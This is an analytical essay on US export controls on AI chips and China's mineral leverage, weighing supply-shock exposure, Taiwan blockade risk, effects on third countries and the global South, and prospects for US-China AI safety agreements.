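China's leverage, like America's, should shrink as it is used. A ban on mineral exports gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, just as a ban on chip exports gives China a reason to build chip factories. Refining is dirty and needs skill, but it is much easier to copy than an EUV machine. The United States probably has more leverage over ten years, but over the next year or two a shortage of magnets could do more harm than a shortage of AI chips.

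### Who would lose more from a shock

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in the supply of semiconductors. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other and so capture indirect dependence, such as that of a carmaker that buys a braking system containing foreign chips. Epoch AI applied this method to a disruption in Taiwan and to a break in trade between the United States and China.

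The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* finds the United States more exposed than China, but it covers the processed materials that go into chips, while Epoch AI looks at finished chips. The two findings can both be right, because China depends more on foreign chips and the United States depends more on foreign materials for making them. That is why each government has restricted the supplies it controls.

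Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and some analysts believe this "silicon shield" has protected it because China will not attack an island whose factories it needs. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that export controls may weaken the shield by cutting China off from those factories' best products. The International Center for Law and Economics adds that Chinese leaders might come to think a war would hurt the American economy more than their own.

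One good reply is that China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Beijing wants unification whatever the economic benefit, and that a government hoping to capture chip factories would not be planning to do without them. A second is that the controls cover only a small part of what Taiwan makes. Chinese companies still buy Taiwan's other chips, and Epoch AI's figure suggests that China would suffer badly if it lost them.

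One version of the argument survives both replies. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Nvidia's newest system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and doubts that factories in Arizona will make a meaningful difference in time. If China came to believe it was about to lose a decisive AI race, it could see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to stop its rival, even if it also did China great harm. The controls make a blockade more likely in such a race, which is when their supporters think the controls matter most. The chance of a blockade is probably low, but the cost would be far larger than any in the New York Fed study.

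### Countries in between

The November rule puts much of its burden on local companies in the five countries it treats as likely routes for smuggling. A Thai cloud company now needs the US government's permission to buy advanced chips, while an American competitor building in Thailand can be exempt. This pushes the five countries towards renting from American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

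The rule also conflicts with the American strategy of winning countries over by supplying them. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recommended special partnerships with Brazil and India to bring them closer to the United States. Sixteen months later, Washington put Brazil on its list of suspect countries. CNAS supports controls on China but warns that relying too much on restrictions will alienate partners and create demand for compute from elsewhere.

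The Gulf states received better treatment. In May 2025 the United States agreed on a plan to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That annual figure is ten times the total basic allowance a country would have had under the abandoned diffusion rule. Malaysian officials could reasonably conclude that access depends on money and diplomacy as much as on the risk of smuggling.

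Countries that resent American terms cannot yet get many chips from China, because Huawei makes too few even for Chinese customers. They can get models, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best ones, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them without permission from either government. The controls therefore leave the United States strong in hardware but weaker in software, where China's models have the advantage of being cheap and not requiring American permission.

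Hardware controls depend on other countries' customs officers and data-centre inspectors. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone and needs a coalition with a large shared market. A policy that treats possible members as suspects makes the coalition harder to build and the controls harder to enforce.

Gupta and Reddie argue that limits on compute ration AI by wealth instead of risk, and amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" in the global South. They add that these limits do nothing about the surveillance systems that foreign companies sell to African, South-East Asian and Latin American governments, because those systems need little compute.

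The second point is sound, but the shortage described in the first mostly has causes other than the controls. At $30,000 a chip, a country would have had to spend $1.5 billion to reach the diffusion rule's cap, before paying for buildings and power, and few poor countries would have come near that. Money and electricity limit them more than the controls do. The controls might even help them a little, since chips that China cannot buy are available to others, although American cloud companies will usually outbid a university in Kenya for them.

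Gupta and Reddie are more persuasive on dependence. A country that can only rent its compute has to accept whatever conditions the owner or the owner's government sets, and it has little reason to expect those conditions to last, because Washington has changed its rules since 2022.

### Racing and agreements

Some people support the controls because they expect AI to be dangerous and want time to make it safe. In the simplest version of the argument, American developers could spend the extra four months of lead on testing and still be as far ahead as they would have been without the controls. Four months is long enough to study one new model carefully, if the developers choose to, but probably not to solve a hard research problem.

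Critics reply that denial makes the race worse. A government that sees its rival trying to hold it back has more reason to treat AI as a national emergency and less reason to believe a proposal to slow down is sincere. It also has more reason to hide its work. CSIS expects China to conceal large clusters, for example at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where nobody would notice the extra electricity use. It thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances one or two years late.

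Secrecy of this kind would be a serious problem for anyone who wants an international agreement, because inspectors have to be able to find the chips. It is hard to measure how much of the secrecy export controls would cause, since China might hide military clusters with or without the controls, as most countries hide military projects. But the owners of smuggled chips, which may make up a third of China's total, cannot declare them to an inspector without admitting how they got them.

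The controls have not prevented diplomacy. At the September 2026 summit, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for discussing serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

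The Shenzhen meeting produced another agreement three days after the rule on rented chips. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the new agreement, and called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

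These results count against the claim that chip controls make cooperation impossible, but they do not show that the controls helped. Both governments gain from a hotline and from keeping humans in charge of their weapons, so neither needed pressure to agree. The two promises do not include inspections or limit how large a model a company may train.

A limit on training would test bargaining power, because the country that is behind would have to give up the chance to catch up. The United States could offer chips in return, perhaps as rented compute that it could withdraw if China broke the agreement. That offer would be worth most in the next few years, while China cannot make enough chips of its own.

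So far Washington has used this leverage for purposes other than safety. In 2025 it relaxed chip controls to get rare-earth magnets, and it licensed exports of the H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. Each trade may have been sensible, but Washington can no longer offer those concessions in exchange for a safety agreement.
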